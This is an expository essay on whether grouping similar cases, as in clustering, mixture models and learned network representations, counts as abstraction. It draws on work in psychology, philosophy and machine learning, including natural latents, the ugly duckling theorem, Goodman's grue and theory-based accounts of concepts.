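# Whether grouping concepts is enough for abstraction, and what more abstraction requires

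## Concepts, groups and the claim that grouping is only a first stage

Abstraction means moving from particular cases to something general. A child who has met a few dogs comes to think about dogs as a kind, and a physics student who has worked with pendulums and springs comes to think about oscillation. Much of the research on abstraction in psychology, philosophy and machine learning concerns grouping, or sorting cases into kinds. People and some machine learning systems group things by visible features, but also by relations that aren't apparent on the surface. On one view, grouping is only the first stage of abstraction, because a real abstraction must also help whoever has it deal with unfamiliar cases, form new hypotheses and work out consequences. Other researchers think that grouping by the right relations is already abstraction.

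### Concepts, representations and distance

A concept, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), is a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use the second again in thinking about planes. Researchers also use the word for the whole body of information that a thinker relies on to recognise birds and reason about them, such as the look of a typical bird, a few remembered examples, and a rough theory of what wings are for. The argument about grouping concerns this body of information. Both sides can agree that a system has an internal state that stands for birds, but they disagree about how much of this information the system must also have.

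A representation is an internal state of a mind or model that stands for something. In a neural network it is usually a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and a list of *n* numbers fixes a point in a space with *n* dimensions. The commonest measure of the distance between two points is Euclidean distance,

$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2},$$

and a small distance stands in for similarity. Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, describes psychological models of this sort, which place each remembered example at its coordinates on dimensions such as size and orientation. The right distance turns out to depend on the dimensions. Euclidean distance fits people's judgements of hue and saturation, which they cannot attend to separately. For shape and colour, which they can, adding up the plain differences works better.

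Grouping, or clustering, means putting items together because their representations are close or because they share an inferred relation. On its own, it produces only a partition, a division of the items into sets that do not overlap. Vector spaces suit this well. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) rates ten mathematical frameworks on how directly each supports thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts. Geometry, which includes vector spaces, supports similarity and categorisation with almost no additions, abstraction and generalisation less directly, and inference only with added machinery. These ratings are judgements about convenience, so a low one does not mean that an operation is impossible. Still, they show roughly where the dispute lies, since the closeness of two points is a reason to group two cases but does not determine what can be inferred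 from the grouping.

A latent relationship is an unstated connection between items that someone has to infer from patterns in the data. Gentner and Rottman (2006), in *Expertise Effects on Sorting Strategies of Causal Phenomena*, built a sorting task around such relationships. They wrote 25 short descriptions of real phenomena, crossing five subjects, such as economics, with five causal structures, such as negative feedback, in which a change sets off a response that counteracts it. Students then sorted 20 of the cards under the other five. Introductory psychology students mostly sorted by subject, while students of physics and integrated science mostly sorted by causal structure. Rottman, Gentner and Goldwater (2012), in *Causal Systems Categories*, reported the same shift with expertise.

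In the 2006 experiment, Gentner and Rottman scored the relatedness of their texts with Latent Semantic Analysis, which places texts in a vector space according to the words they use. Pairs from the same subject averaged 0.21, and pairs with the same causal structure averaged 0.10. A program that grouped the cards by closeness in that space would therefore have tended to sort them by subject, as the novices did. Another space might well place the feedback cards close together, so the result is evidence against one old measure of word use, not against vectors in general.

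### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means answering for a case between those one has learned from, and extrapolation means answering for a case outside them. The difference is easy to see with a single quantity, such as temperature. If a model has learned a house's heating demand from days between 0 and 20 degrees, a forecast for 12 degrees is interpolation and a forecast for minus 15 is extrapolation.

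With hundreds of quantities, "between" needs a definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the standard one, the convex hull. A new point lies inside the hull of the training examples if it is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to one. They argue that this almost never happens in high dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d* examples. At *d* = 100 that is roughly eleven trillion. By this definition an ordinary image classifier extrapolates on practically every test image, so the term no longer distinguishes hard cases from easy ones.

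Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that one should look at the network's own representations. In the last hidden layer, just before the answer, most test cases lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse for a pretrained network, where at most 14 percent of test images fell inside once they used thirty dimensions. So the result depends on the network and the space. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that accuracy tracked closeness to the training examples better than it tracked being inside the hull, which is a good reason not to rely much on the hull. For the argument about abstraction, extrapolation is better defined more loosely, as giving correct answers outside the range of the examples in quantities that matter to the problem, such as the outdoor temperature.

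### A thermostat, sweating and a central bank

Suppose a system is given descriptions of thousands of processes and groups three of them together: a thermostat, sweating, and a central bank's interest-rate policy. The three have little in common on the surface, but all are cases of negative feedback, because each corrects deviations from a target. The thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting, sweating cools a body that is too warm, and the bank raises interest rates when inflation is above its goal.

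Suppose the system knows only that these three belong together. It can identify whether sweating and the thermostat are in the same group. If its representations are good enough, it can also add a fourth process that lies close to the first three. But it cannot identify what the members do or predict what would happen to one of them if somebody interfered with it.

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, makes the same point with an imaginary wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Speakers, doorknobs and cats are grivey, but microphones and dogs are not. Someone could use the wand to sort everything correctly and still not know what being grivey means, because nothing follows from it. A person clearing an attic full of boxes with coloured stickers is in the same position until they learn that red means "throw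 away". Following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom holds that describing is "classification with consequences", and that sorting without consequences is mere labelling. Even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings in this bare sense, by rusting in some and not in others.

Someone who has the concept of negative feedback is much better off. Take a day colder than any on record. This person expects the heating to run for longer, and expects the room to cool only if the heating is already running all the time and still cannot keep up. Told that a patient has a fever, the same person may suspect that the body's target has moved up and that the cooling works perfectly well, which is a conjecture that a doctor can check. And the person can say what happens if someone holds a candle under the thermostat: the heating goes off and the rest of the house gets cold. None of this is in the statement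 that the three cases belong together. (Some of it does draw on knowledge of houses and bodies, so the concept of feedback does not do all the work by itself.)

### The argument and where it comes from

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Grouping records which cases go together.
2. A record of which cases go together does not by itself (a) extend beyond the cases seen, (b) suggest new hypotheses or (c) tell what follows.
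3. An abstraction must do all three.
4. So grouping is at most the first stage of abstraction.

The argument draws on several sources. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) is the closest to requirement (a), since it describes abstracting a concept as extending it to novel situations. Mitchell's example is "bridge", which people extend from the Golden Gate to the bridge of a nose, a bridge made of ants and the bridging of the gender gap. Extending a concept to a new kind of case is a different skill from applying a known relation to new values, as in forecasting the heating on a record cold day, and a system could be good at either and poor at the other.

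Requirement (b) appears in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), which treats abstraction as building new mental structures that make new patterns thinkable, and traces the idea to Kant. *Abduction Without a Body* (2026), on how scientists and machines arrive at hypotheses, proposes measuring this by counting the inferences that a new representation makes possible and comparing how much work the same inference takes in the old representation and the new. Requirement (c) is Brandom's. He adds, with the philosopher Michael Dummett, that to grasp an expression one must know both when it applies and what follows from applying it, and a grouping covers only when it applies.

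*Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* (Kessler, Proske and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing how far premise 2 holds for actual people. One training programme taught participants to recognise four causal structures across different subjects. A separate tutorial taught how those structures behave when someone changes a variable. Everyone then had to steer ten small simulated systems to a target state, with the correct causal diagram in front of them. Of the 45 people who had only the recognition training, seven sorted reliably, meaning they placed at least nine of twelve cards by causal structure. These seven reached the target in 54 percent of the systems on average, no better than the control group. The seven reliable sorters who had only the tutorial averaged 71 percent.

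Recognition was of some use, since the first seven did well at an earlier stage where they had to work out the diagram for themselves. But it seems possible to recognise a structure without knowing how it behaves. The evidence for this is weak because the subgroups are tiny and the advantage of reliable sorters over the rest in steering the systems did not differ significantly between the training groups.

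Grouping can be a first stage in the sense that other abilities build on it, but people do not finish grouping before they start using those abilities. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999), in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize*, argue that categorisation is only one function of concepts, alongside inference, explanation, planning and learning, and that these functions change one another. They cite an experiment by Brian Ross in which people diagnosed invented diseases and then chose treatments that depended on only some of the symptoms. Afterwards, people made more accurate diagnoses from those symptoms than from the others, so using the category had changed it.

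The opposing view is that forming a concept is just clustering in a sufficiently abstract space. *Unification of Clustering Concept Formation Categorization and Analogy Making* gives the example of an infant who forms the concepts of fruit and vegetable before knowing either word. On this view, an abstraction is complete before a thinker uses it to make predictions, conjectures and inferences.

### Which sense of "abstraction"

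The two sides disagree about premise 3, and the answer depends on what "abstract" means. Hampton points out that the word has several senses. "Loyalty" is an abstract noun because it names nothing physical, and a Rothko is abstract art because it portrays nothing recognisable. Here, an abstraction is a representation that keeps what several cases share and drops the rest. Negative feedback is an abstraction from thermostats and sweat in this sense, even though both are physical. The question is whether such a representation must also support the three further uses before it counts as abstract.

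Hampton distinguishes three levels within this sense. The lowest is storing what is relevant and discarding everything else, as a pigeon does when it learns to peck a red key and then pecks at similar shades. The next is forming a type. A physician may at first group several patients only because they all have headaches, night sweats and loss of appetite. The physician later hypothesizes that the cases have a common cause, perhaps an infection or a toxin, and for Hampton this hypothesis creates the type. The highest level is a hierarchy of types, which determines what questions make sense, so that one can ask about a car's age but not about its beliefs.

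The physician starts with a group and then forms a hypothesis, which matches the argument almost exactly. But Hampton counts what the pigeon does as abstraction too, so his scheme supports the claim that grouping is a first stage but not the claim that grouping isn't abstraction at all.

Shani instead defines each operation separately. Abstraction forms a concept from a set of instances, generalisation determines whether a new instance fits a concept, and inference draws new conclusions from existing conceptual knowledge. By these definitions, a thinker could be capable of abstraction but not generalisation or inference, and premise 3 would require abstraction to do the work of several operations. In people, at least, the operations seem to occur together. In the three experiments in *Constructing causal stories*, participants forgot or misremembered details that did not matter to their goal,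 and the causal story they settled on shaped how they applied their knowledge to new situations.

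## How grouping works and how much it already achieves

A program can sort items into groups without being given the groups in advance. It puts items whose representations lie close together in the same group, then ignores the differences between them. The case for calling this abstraction rests on how much such a simple procedure can do.

### Groups around a centre

*Unification of Clustering Concept Formation Categorization and Analogy Making* illustrates the procedure with fruit and vegetables, plotted by sweetness and skin hardness. For example, six kinds could have these invented scores from 0 to 10: (1, 7), (2, 8), (3, 6), (7, 2), (8, 3) and (9, 1). The first three are vegetables, but the program receives only the scores.

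The best-known method is k-means, where *k* is the number of groups that the user asks for. It starts with *k* arbitrary centres and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each item to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of its items.

Suppose *k* is 2 and both starting centres are vegetables, (1, 7) and (3, 6). All three fruits are nearer to (3, 6), so they join its group, and that group's centre moves to (6.75, 3). The other centre moves to (1.5, 7.5), which is now closer to the vegetable at (3, 6), so that vegetable switches groups. The centres then settle at (2, 7) and (8, 2).

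No round can increase the total squared distance between the items and their centres,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ is a group and $\mu_j$ its centre. The loop therefore always ends, although a bad start can leave it with a poor grouping. Afterwards two centres stand in for six items, and whatever distinguished one vegetable from another is gone.

The procedure looks circular, since the groups depend on the centres and the centres depend on the groups. The essay *Natural Latents*, an informal introduction to a mathematical theory of concepts, finds the same circle in the concept of a dog: what counts as a dog depends on the general properties of dogs, which depend on what counts as a dog. In a reply to a reader, its author compares this to two equations in two unknowns. Each equation defines one unknown in terms of the other, and together they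 usually have only a few solutions. (The choice of axes is a separate problem, as the author concedes.)

Psychologists use a similar calculation to model how people place a new item. In the Generalized Context Model, which *Unification* also describes, a person compares the new item *i* with every remembered item *j*. The distance is

$$d_{ij} = \Big( \sum_k w_k \, |x_{ik} - x_{jk}|^r \Big)^{1/r},$$

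where $w_k$ is the weight of dimension *k*, and similarity falls off exponentially as the distance grows. The probability of choosing a category is the item's total similarity to members of that category, divided by its total similarity to everything the person remembers. The model takes the categories for granted, so it covers sorting but not how groups form. It also shows how much depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose.

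### Groups as hidden causes

K-means puts each item in exactly one group. A tomato at (4, 4) goes with the vegetables because its squared distance from their centre is 13, compared with 20 from the fruits' centre. The resulting grouping doesn't show that the tomato was only slightly closer to the vegetables.

A mixture model does. It treats the group as an unobserved cause of the item's features and works out how probable each cause is. The model supposes that chance first picks group *j* with probability $\pi_j$, and that the group then produces features *x* with probability $p(x \mid j)$. Once someone has seen the features, the probability that group *j* produced them is

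$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\pi_j \, p(x \mid j)}{\sum_l \pi_l \, p(x \mid l)}.$$

Suppose fruits and vegetables are equally common and each kind scatters around its centre in a bell-shaped cloud with a variance of 4 in every direction. The tomato then has a 0.71 probability of being a vegetable. With a variance of 1, the probability rises to 0.97, and as the variance shrinks towards zero, it approaches 1, which matches the k-means assignment. The model is usually fitted using the k-means loop with fractional membership, so the tomato with a 0.71 probability of being a vegetable counts as 0.71 of an item when the program recalculates the vegetable centre.

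This is about the simplest formal version of a latent relationship, in which two items belong together because the same unobserved cause probably produced both. The word "cause" is loose here, because the fit shows only that the data look as if two sources had produced them, and it would be equally good if no such sources existed.

### Grouping by relation

Sweetness and hardness are measurable features of individual items. A thermostat and a central bank belong together because of how their parts interact, and a program can group them by distance only if its representations place items with similar interactions close together.

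Networks can learn representations that do this. Rogers and McClelland's *Semantic Cognition* (2003) describes a 1986 experiment in which Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on three generations of two families. The input was a person and a relation, such as Colin and "father", and the correct output was another person, here James. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input made any two people alike. After training, the internal vectors coded family along one direction and generation along another. People of the same generation in different families had become similar in that respect, only because they had similar places in the tree. The network also gave correct answers about some relations Hinton had left out of training.

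Analogies are harder to explain by grouping. *Unification* discusses one made by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. His one-year-old daughter loved the noisy button on a hand-held vacuum cleaner, then found a second button and pressed it, but nothing happened. Hofstadter immediately remembered being fascinated by superscripts, which stand for powers, when he was eight, and then learning from his father that subscripts only distinguish variables. The proposed explanation is that memory discards a situation's most specific details first, leaving a core: a child, an enjoyable feature, a similar second feature and a disappointment. These cores are points in a space like any others, and the analogy occurs when two of them are grouped together.

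I'd be more convinced by this if it were clearer how memory comes to treat the colour of the vacuum cleaner as a detail, but not the disappointment.

 

Matching by role picks out the right correspondences in simple cases. In one analogy from *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008), billiard balls correspond to gas molecules and speed corresponds to temperature, although a billiard ball and a molecule have almost nothing in common except their role.

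Some methods group items without using distance. In *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction*, Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018) use symmetries, which are sets of transformations that one can combine and undo. Two items belong together if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. If the set contains only changing a whole number's sign and leaving it unchanged, 1000 belongs with −1000 and not with 999. Using shifts and rotations puts all congruent polygons in the same group, and adding changes of scale merges these groups into larger groups of similar polygons.

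### Abstraction as a partition

Yu and colleagues equate abstraction with grouping, writing that "An abstraction is a partition, and vice versa." A partition can also be described as an equivalence relation, such as "has the same colour as". Such a relation holds between each thing and itself, works in both directions, and holds between *a* and *c* whenever it holds between *a* and *b* and between *b* and *c*. On this view, to abstract is to treat equivalent things as the same thing. The groups don't need names, so a classifier that always swaps the labels of two groups still draws the right partition even though it gets every label wrong.

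Under this definition, one partition is coarser, or more abstract, than another if any two items that are together in the finer partition are also together in the coarser one. Vertebrates and invertebrates form a coarser partition than fish, birds, mammals and molluscs. Some partitions are not comparable. Grouping bats, dogs and eagles by whether they are mammals puts bats with dogs, while grouping them by whether they fly puts bats with eagles, so neither partition is more abstract than the other. Using both distinctions at once separates all three animals, and the finest partition coarser than both puts all three together.

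The definition is also very permissive, because it counts every partition as an abstraction, including the division of the world into grivey and non-grivey things. Three items have 5 partitions, ten have 115,975 and thirteen have more than 27 million. Symmetry narrows these down only if we consider just certain kinds of symmetry, because Yu and colleagues prove that every partition comes from some symmetry. If any two members of the same group can be swapped, the sets of interchangeable items are the original groups.

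They prefer partitions with a clear mechanism behind them, partly because a mechanism may transfer to a new set. For example, someone who divides people into men and women by sex can also divide chickens into hens and roosters. That seems right, but it is a problem for the claim that an abstraction is just a partition, because the partition of people contains no information about chickens. The criterion that produced the partition is what transfers.

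### What makes a group a good one

John Wentworth, who works on a theory of natural abstractions, distinguishes good groups from arbitrary ones by testing whether the members are independent given the group's summary. For example, someone who knows the general properties of dogs learns nothing more about Fido by examining Rex. If the group is a bell-shaped cloud of points, the summary is its mean and variance, and once these are known, one point doesn't help predict another. "Grivey" fails this test because two grivey cats are alike in many ways that can't be predicted from the label.

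Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a paper that shares its title with the essay, give the current formal version. Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be observations of different parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a candidate summary. The independence condition, which they call mediation, is

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda).$$

Mediation alone is too easy to satisfy. With two observations, a complete copy of the first satisfies it, because someone who has the copy learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also require redundancy, which means that one can work out the summary from any single part. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. One can work it out from any large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are independent.

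They use these conditions to prove a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different concepts. If Alice's summary meets both conditions, it can be computed from any summary of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Weaker conditions don't guarantee this. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his summary, so Alice's must be computable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

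This is probably the best reply to the objection that groups are arbitrary, because it describes concepts that different minds would have reason to share. But it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts, and such summaries do not always exist. For example, three flips of a biased coin have no such summary, because a single flip does not reveal the bias, but two batches of 500 flips approximately have one. Similarly, a single dog may have three legs, so the essay uses large random sets of dogs as the parts.

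### What a group lets one infer

The same independence can hold between the features of a single animal, and then membership in a group connects them. Suppose that a population is half birds and half mammals, with these invented probabilities:

| Group | Share of animals | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mammals | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Before anyone has observed an animal, the probability that it lays eggs is 0.50. Then someone sees it fly. The probability that it is a bird becomes

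$$P(\text{bird} \mid \text{flies}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95.$$

If flying and egg-laying are independent within each group, the probability of eggs is an average of the two groups' figures, weighted by how probable each group now is:

$$P(\text{eggs} \mid \text{flies}) \approx 0.947 \times 0.95 + 0.053 \times 0.05 \approx 0.90.$$

The estimate has risen from 0.50 to 0.90, even though the observer has never seen this animal before and has not looked for eggs. A bat would also get 0.90, so an inference that holds for flying animals in general can still be wrong about an individual.

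Redundancy holds only roughly in this table. Uncertainty about the group starts at one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Learning whether the animal flies reduces it to about 0.38 bits on average, and learning whether it lays eggs reduces it to about 0.29.

Groups also save storage. With 20 yes-or-no features, a complete table of how often each combination occurs needs over a million numbers, whereas two groups need 41 if the features are independent within each group. *Neural Categories*, an essay on why minds might use categories, describes a group as a central unit that receives the observed features and predicts the others. Linking each feature to this unit takes far fewer connections than linking every pair. But the unit cannot record exceptions, such as a group whose red members never glow in the dark but are otherwise typical.

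Typicality is also consistent with this account. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* places robins and sparrows near the centre of the bird cluster and penguins further out, and holds that the category follows from how actual birds are distributed.

This affects premise 2 of the argument, that a record of which cases go together does not show what follows. The premise is true of a bare partition, but grouping methods usually also keep a summary, such as a centre or a set of probabilities. A group with a summary gives some information about what follows, so it already provides more than Brandom's wand.

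### A network that learns its own categories

The bird example assumes the groups already exist. Rogers and McClelland show how a network can form groups and make similar inferences without storing any explicit category. They use a network designed by David Rumelhart, with eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). Given an item and a relation, the network must activate the right attributes. For "canary" and "can", these are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each item has its own input unit, so a pine is at first no more similar to an oak than to a salmon.

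A layer of eight units lies between input and output, and its activity is the network's representation of the item. After every example, the learning algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. After 50 passes through the training set, the representations of the eight items were still nearly the same. After 100 passes, plants had separated from animals, and after 150, trees had separated from flowers and birds from fish. The training set did include names such as "bird", but Rogers and McClelland argue that the structure comes from how properties vary together and doesn't depend on names.

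The network does not always learn the more common property first. Three of the items are yellow and only two have wings, yet it learned that the canary has wings before it learned that the canary is yellow. Wings occur together with feathers and flying, so what the network learns about the robin also helps with the canary, while yellowness does not consistently occur with any other property.

In an earlier demonstration, Rumelhart gave the network only one fact about a sparrow, that it is a bird. The procedure left the connections unchanged and adjusted the activity of the representation units until the output was as close as possible to "bird". The resulting pattern resembled those for the robin and the canary. When queried about the sparrow's other properties, the network strongly activated wings, feathers and flying. It partly activated singing and being red, which are each true of only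 one of those two birds. The procedure would have worked much the same way for an unnamed thing that flaps its wings and flies off.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why broad categories come first. They study a simpler network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, and show that learning depends on the correlations between items and properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the matrix of correlations into separate patterns,

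$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha \, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T,$$

where $v^\alpha$ picks out a contrast between items, $u^\alpha$ the properties that go with it, and $s_\alpha$ its strength. Starting from very small connections, the network learns a pattern in a time roughly proportional to $1/s_\alpha$, so the strong patterns come first.

In a small example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one further property of its own. The patterns in these properties have strengths in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. The strongest is what all four share, the next is the contrast between animals and plants, and the last two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. The finer contrasts take roughly one and a half times as long to learn as the contrast between animals and plants. The researchers chose the properties in these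 toy worlds, but the results show that a hierarchy of categories can come from predicting properties alone.

### Where the inferences come from

The result from Saxe and colleagues also shows that grouping is limited to applying what known cases have in common to new ones. The categories in their model come from correlations in the training data, so different correlations would have produced different categories. Likewise, the 0.90 in the bird example follows from the numbers in the table and the assumption of independence. Anyone who had recorded flying and egg-laying together in the same population could have found the answer in those records.

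Statisticians have made this point about latent variables generally. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that they "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". If verbal ability is defined as whatever certain tests have in common, then for Everitt the term is shorthand for the correlations between those tests. Everitt still thought the concept could be extremely helpful to a scientist who already has a theory and wants a counterpart for its terms in the data, though in that case the scientist supplies the theory.

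A summary can also lose information that was in the data. In *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning*, Yu and Varshney (2026) attach probabilities to partitions and use them to draw conclusions about the original cases. In their example, a die lands on an odd number with probability 0.6 and on a number from 1 to 4 with probability 0.7. Both facts fit a die that never shows a five and one that shows a five 30 percent of the time. Yu and Varshney choose the most even distribution that fits. One version of their method gives a five a probability of 0.18, which is a sensible guess, but only more data about the die could show whether it is right.

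More data of the same kind would not answer every question. Yu and Varshney note that such rules summarise observations and, without additional assumptions, do not determine how a system responds to an intervention. Suppose someone clips the wings of every flying animal in the population. Half of the population should still lay eggs. But if one enters "does not fly" into the same calculation as before, the probability of eggs comes out at about 0.14, because animals that don't fly are usually mammals. One gets the right answer by assuming that being a bird makes an animal both fly and lay eggs. The numbers in the table fit that assumption, but they fit equally well a strange world in which flying turns an animal into a bird, and being a bird makes it lay eggs. In that world, clipping wings would reduce the probability of eggs to 0.14.

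## Why similarity does not settle what belongs together

In most of the examples so far, someone chose the features before grouping the items: sweetness and hardness for the vegetables, flying and egg-laying for the animals. Other features would have produced different groups from the same items. Starting from this choice, philosophers and psychologists made several arguments against the idea that things belong together because they are similar. Most of these arguments were made before neural networks could learn useful features from data.

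### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every feature counts equally, any two things are exactly as similar as any other two. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Three birds are enough to prove a small version of the ugly duckling theorem. Let A and B be swans and C the duckling, and treat a feature as the class of things that have it, so that being a swan is {A, B}. There are eight possible classes of these birds: the empty class, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}.

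| Pair | Classes with both | Only the first bird | Only the second bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B}, {A, B, C} | {A}, {A, C} | {B}, {B, C} |
| A and C | {A, C}, {A, B, C} | {A}, {A, B} | {C}, {B, C} |
| B and C | {B, C}, {A, B, C} | {B}, {A, B} | {C}, {A, C} |

Every pair of birds shares two classes, and each bird in a pair belongs to two that the other does not. If resemblance is the number of shared classes divided by the number that contain at least one of the two birds, it is 2/6, or one third, for every pair. The same holds for *n* things. A class that contains two particular things can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2, so any two things share $2^{n-2}$ classes.

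{A, C} can be defined from ordinary features, even if it doesn't seem like a real feature itself. Suppose A is white and hatched first, B is white and hatched later, and C is neither white nor first. Then {A, C} contains exactly the birds that are white if and only if they hatched first. Anyone who accepts "white" and "hatched first" as features, and allows "and", "or" and "not" to combine them, can define all eight classes.

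In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson looks for a principled way to exclude the odd features. Counting only features that something has makes no difference, because here it excludes only the empty class. Counting only the most specific descriptions, such as "lands on four" for a die, excludes too much, because two different things then share no features and don't resemble each other at all. Blumson argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's theory has the same result, because it allows features to be combined with "and" but not with "or" or "not", which leaves each thing with at most one feature.

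Blumson solves this by keeping all the features and weighting them by how natural or important they are. If {A, B} has a weight of 5 and every other class a weight of 1, the two swans share 6 units out of 10, and a swan and the duckling share 2 out of 10. This gives the right answer only because {A, B} was given the larger weight. If {B, C} had the weight of 5 instead, the duckling would be the closest match for swan B. Similarity is therefore still usable once the features have weights, but the theorem shows that the weights cannot come from counting shared features.

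### Grue and the case against similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about prediction. Something is "grue" if it is green and was examined before 2050, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The same observations therefore support predicting both that an emerald first examined in 2050 will be green and that it will be blue.

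Grue looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", which means grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, replies that this argument needs a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, which exists only in contrived circumstances. Ordinarily, further facts distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction can use them. That seems right, but it doesn't help a method that only records which past cases went together, because the recorded emeralds form the same group under either word. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated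 grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proved a general theorem that covers both.

Goodman's wider attack appears in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He is certain, he writes, that the future will resemble the past, but he has no idea in which way. His illustration is a graph with several measurements on a straight line. The next point could continue the line, but it could also lie on a curve that passes through all the earlier points and then goes somewhere else. For measurements of 1, 2 and 3 at the positions 1, 2 and 3, every curve of the form

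$$y = x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

fits perfectly. At position 4 it gives 4 + 6*c*, which can be any number at all. Every possible next point is similar to the earlier ones along some curve, so Goodman thinks that our habits of prediction determine what we count as similar, and not the other way round.

In another of his examples, one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Similarity between every pair therefore doesn't guarantee a feature shared by the whole group.

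Goodman accepts the reply that things are similar only in some respect, but argues that this makes similarity redundant, because to call two discs similar in being partly red is just to call both partly red. He also considers weighting features by importance, as Blumson later did, but objects that importance changes with the context. Which bags at an airport check-in are most alike depends on who is comparing them, since a bystander may notice colour and shape, while the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination.

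For a philosopher who wants similarity to support fixed distinctions, this is a serious problem. It is much less of one for a psychologist, who can try to measure how the weights change. Amos Tversky's model from 1977 does this by giving two things *a* and *b* the sets of features *A* and *B* and defining their similarity as

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

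where *f* measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features add to the total, and features that only one of the two has subtract from it. When *α* and *β* differ, similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison, which no distance allows. People did in fact judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Salience also shifted in a predictable way. When people compared only European countries, being European made little difference, but it began to count once the list included a country from elsewhere.

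### Theories, and a round object three inches across

A measure of salience does not explain why some features are salient. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that this depends on people's theories about the world. Plums and lawnmowers have endless features in common, since both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001, and neither can hear well. Nobody groups them, because nobody has a theory in which these features matter. Conversely, someone who sees a guest jump into a swimming pool fully dressed may decide that the guest is drunk. Nobody would list this behavior as a typical feature of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain it.

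On this view, a person puts an instance under the concept that best explains it, and much of the similarity people see within a category comes from already having the category. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, the view appealed to people partly because they were dissatisfied with prototypes, the averages or ideal examples around which categories supposedly form. Prototypes adjust passively to new stimuli, so a thinker has little to revise on purpose.

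Lance Rips took on the similarity view in a 1989 chapter, *Similarity, typicality, and categorization*. The view has an obvious appeal. A white object with an elliptical profile looks more like the eggs one knows than like most other things, so one takes it for an egg. But if similarity decides membership, nothing should be more similar to one category and yet likelier to belong to another. Rips asked people to imagine an object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they had seen. With a quarter of one inch and a pizza of five, this is a round object three inches across. People tended to find it more similar to the quarter but likelier to be a pizza, because pizzas vary in size and quarters do not. (Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, describes the similarity judgements as about even, which would still leave a gap between the two answers.)

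Rips described two further cases. In the first, an environmental accident turned a bird-like creature into something like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect but, by a small margin, more likely to be a bird. The second, from work with Allan Collins, used distributions of quantities such as daily temperature. Suppose one town is nearly always about 10 degrees or about 30, while another has temperatures spread evenly between 15 and 35. A day of 20 degrees is average for the first town, but it probably comes from the second. People tended to judge similarity by closeness to the average, and membership by how often such values occur.

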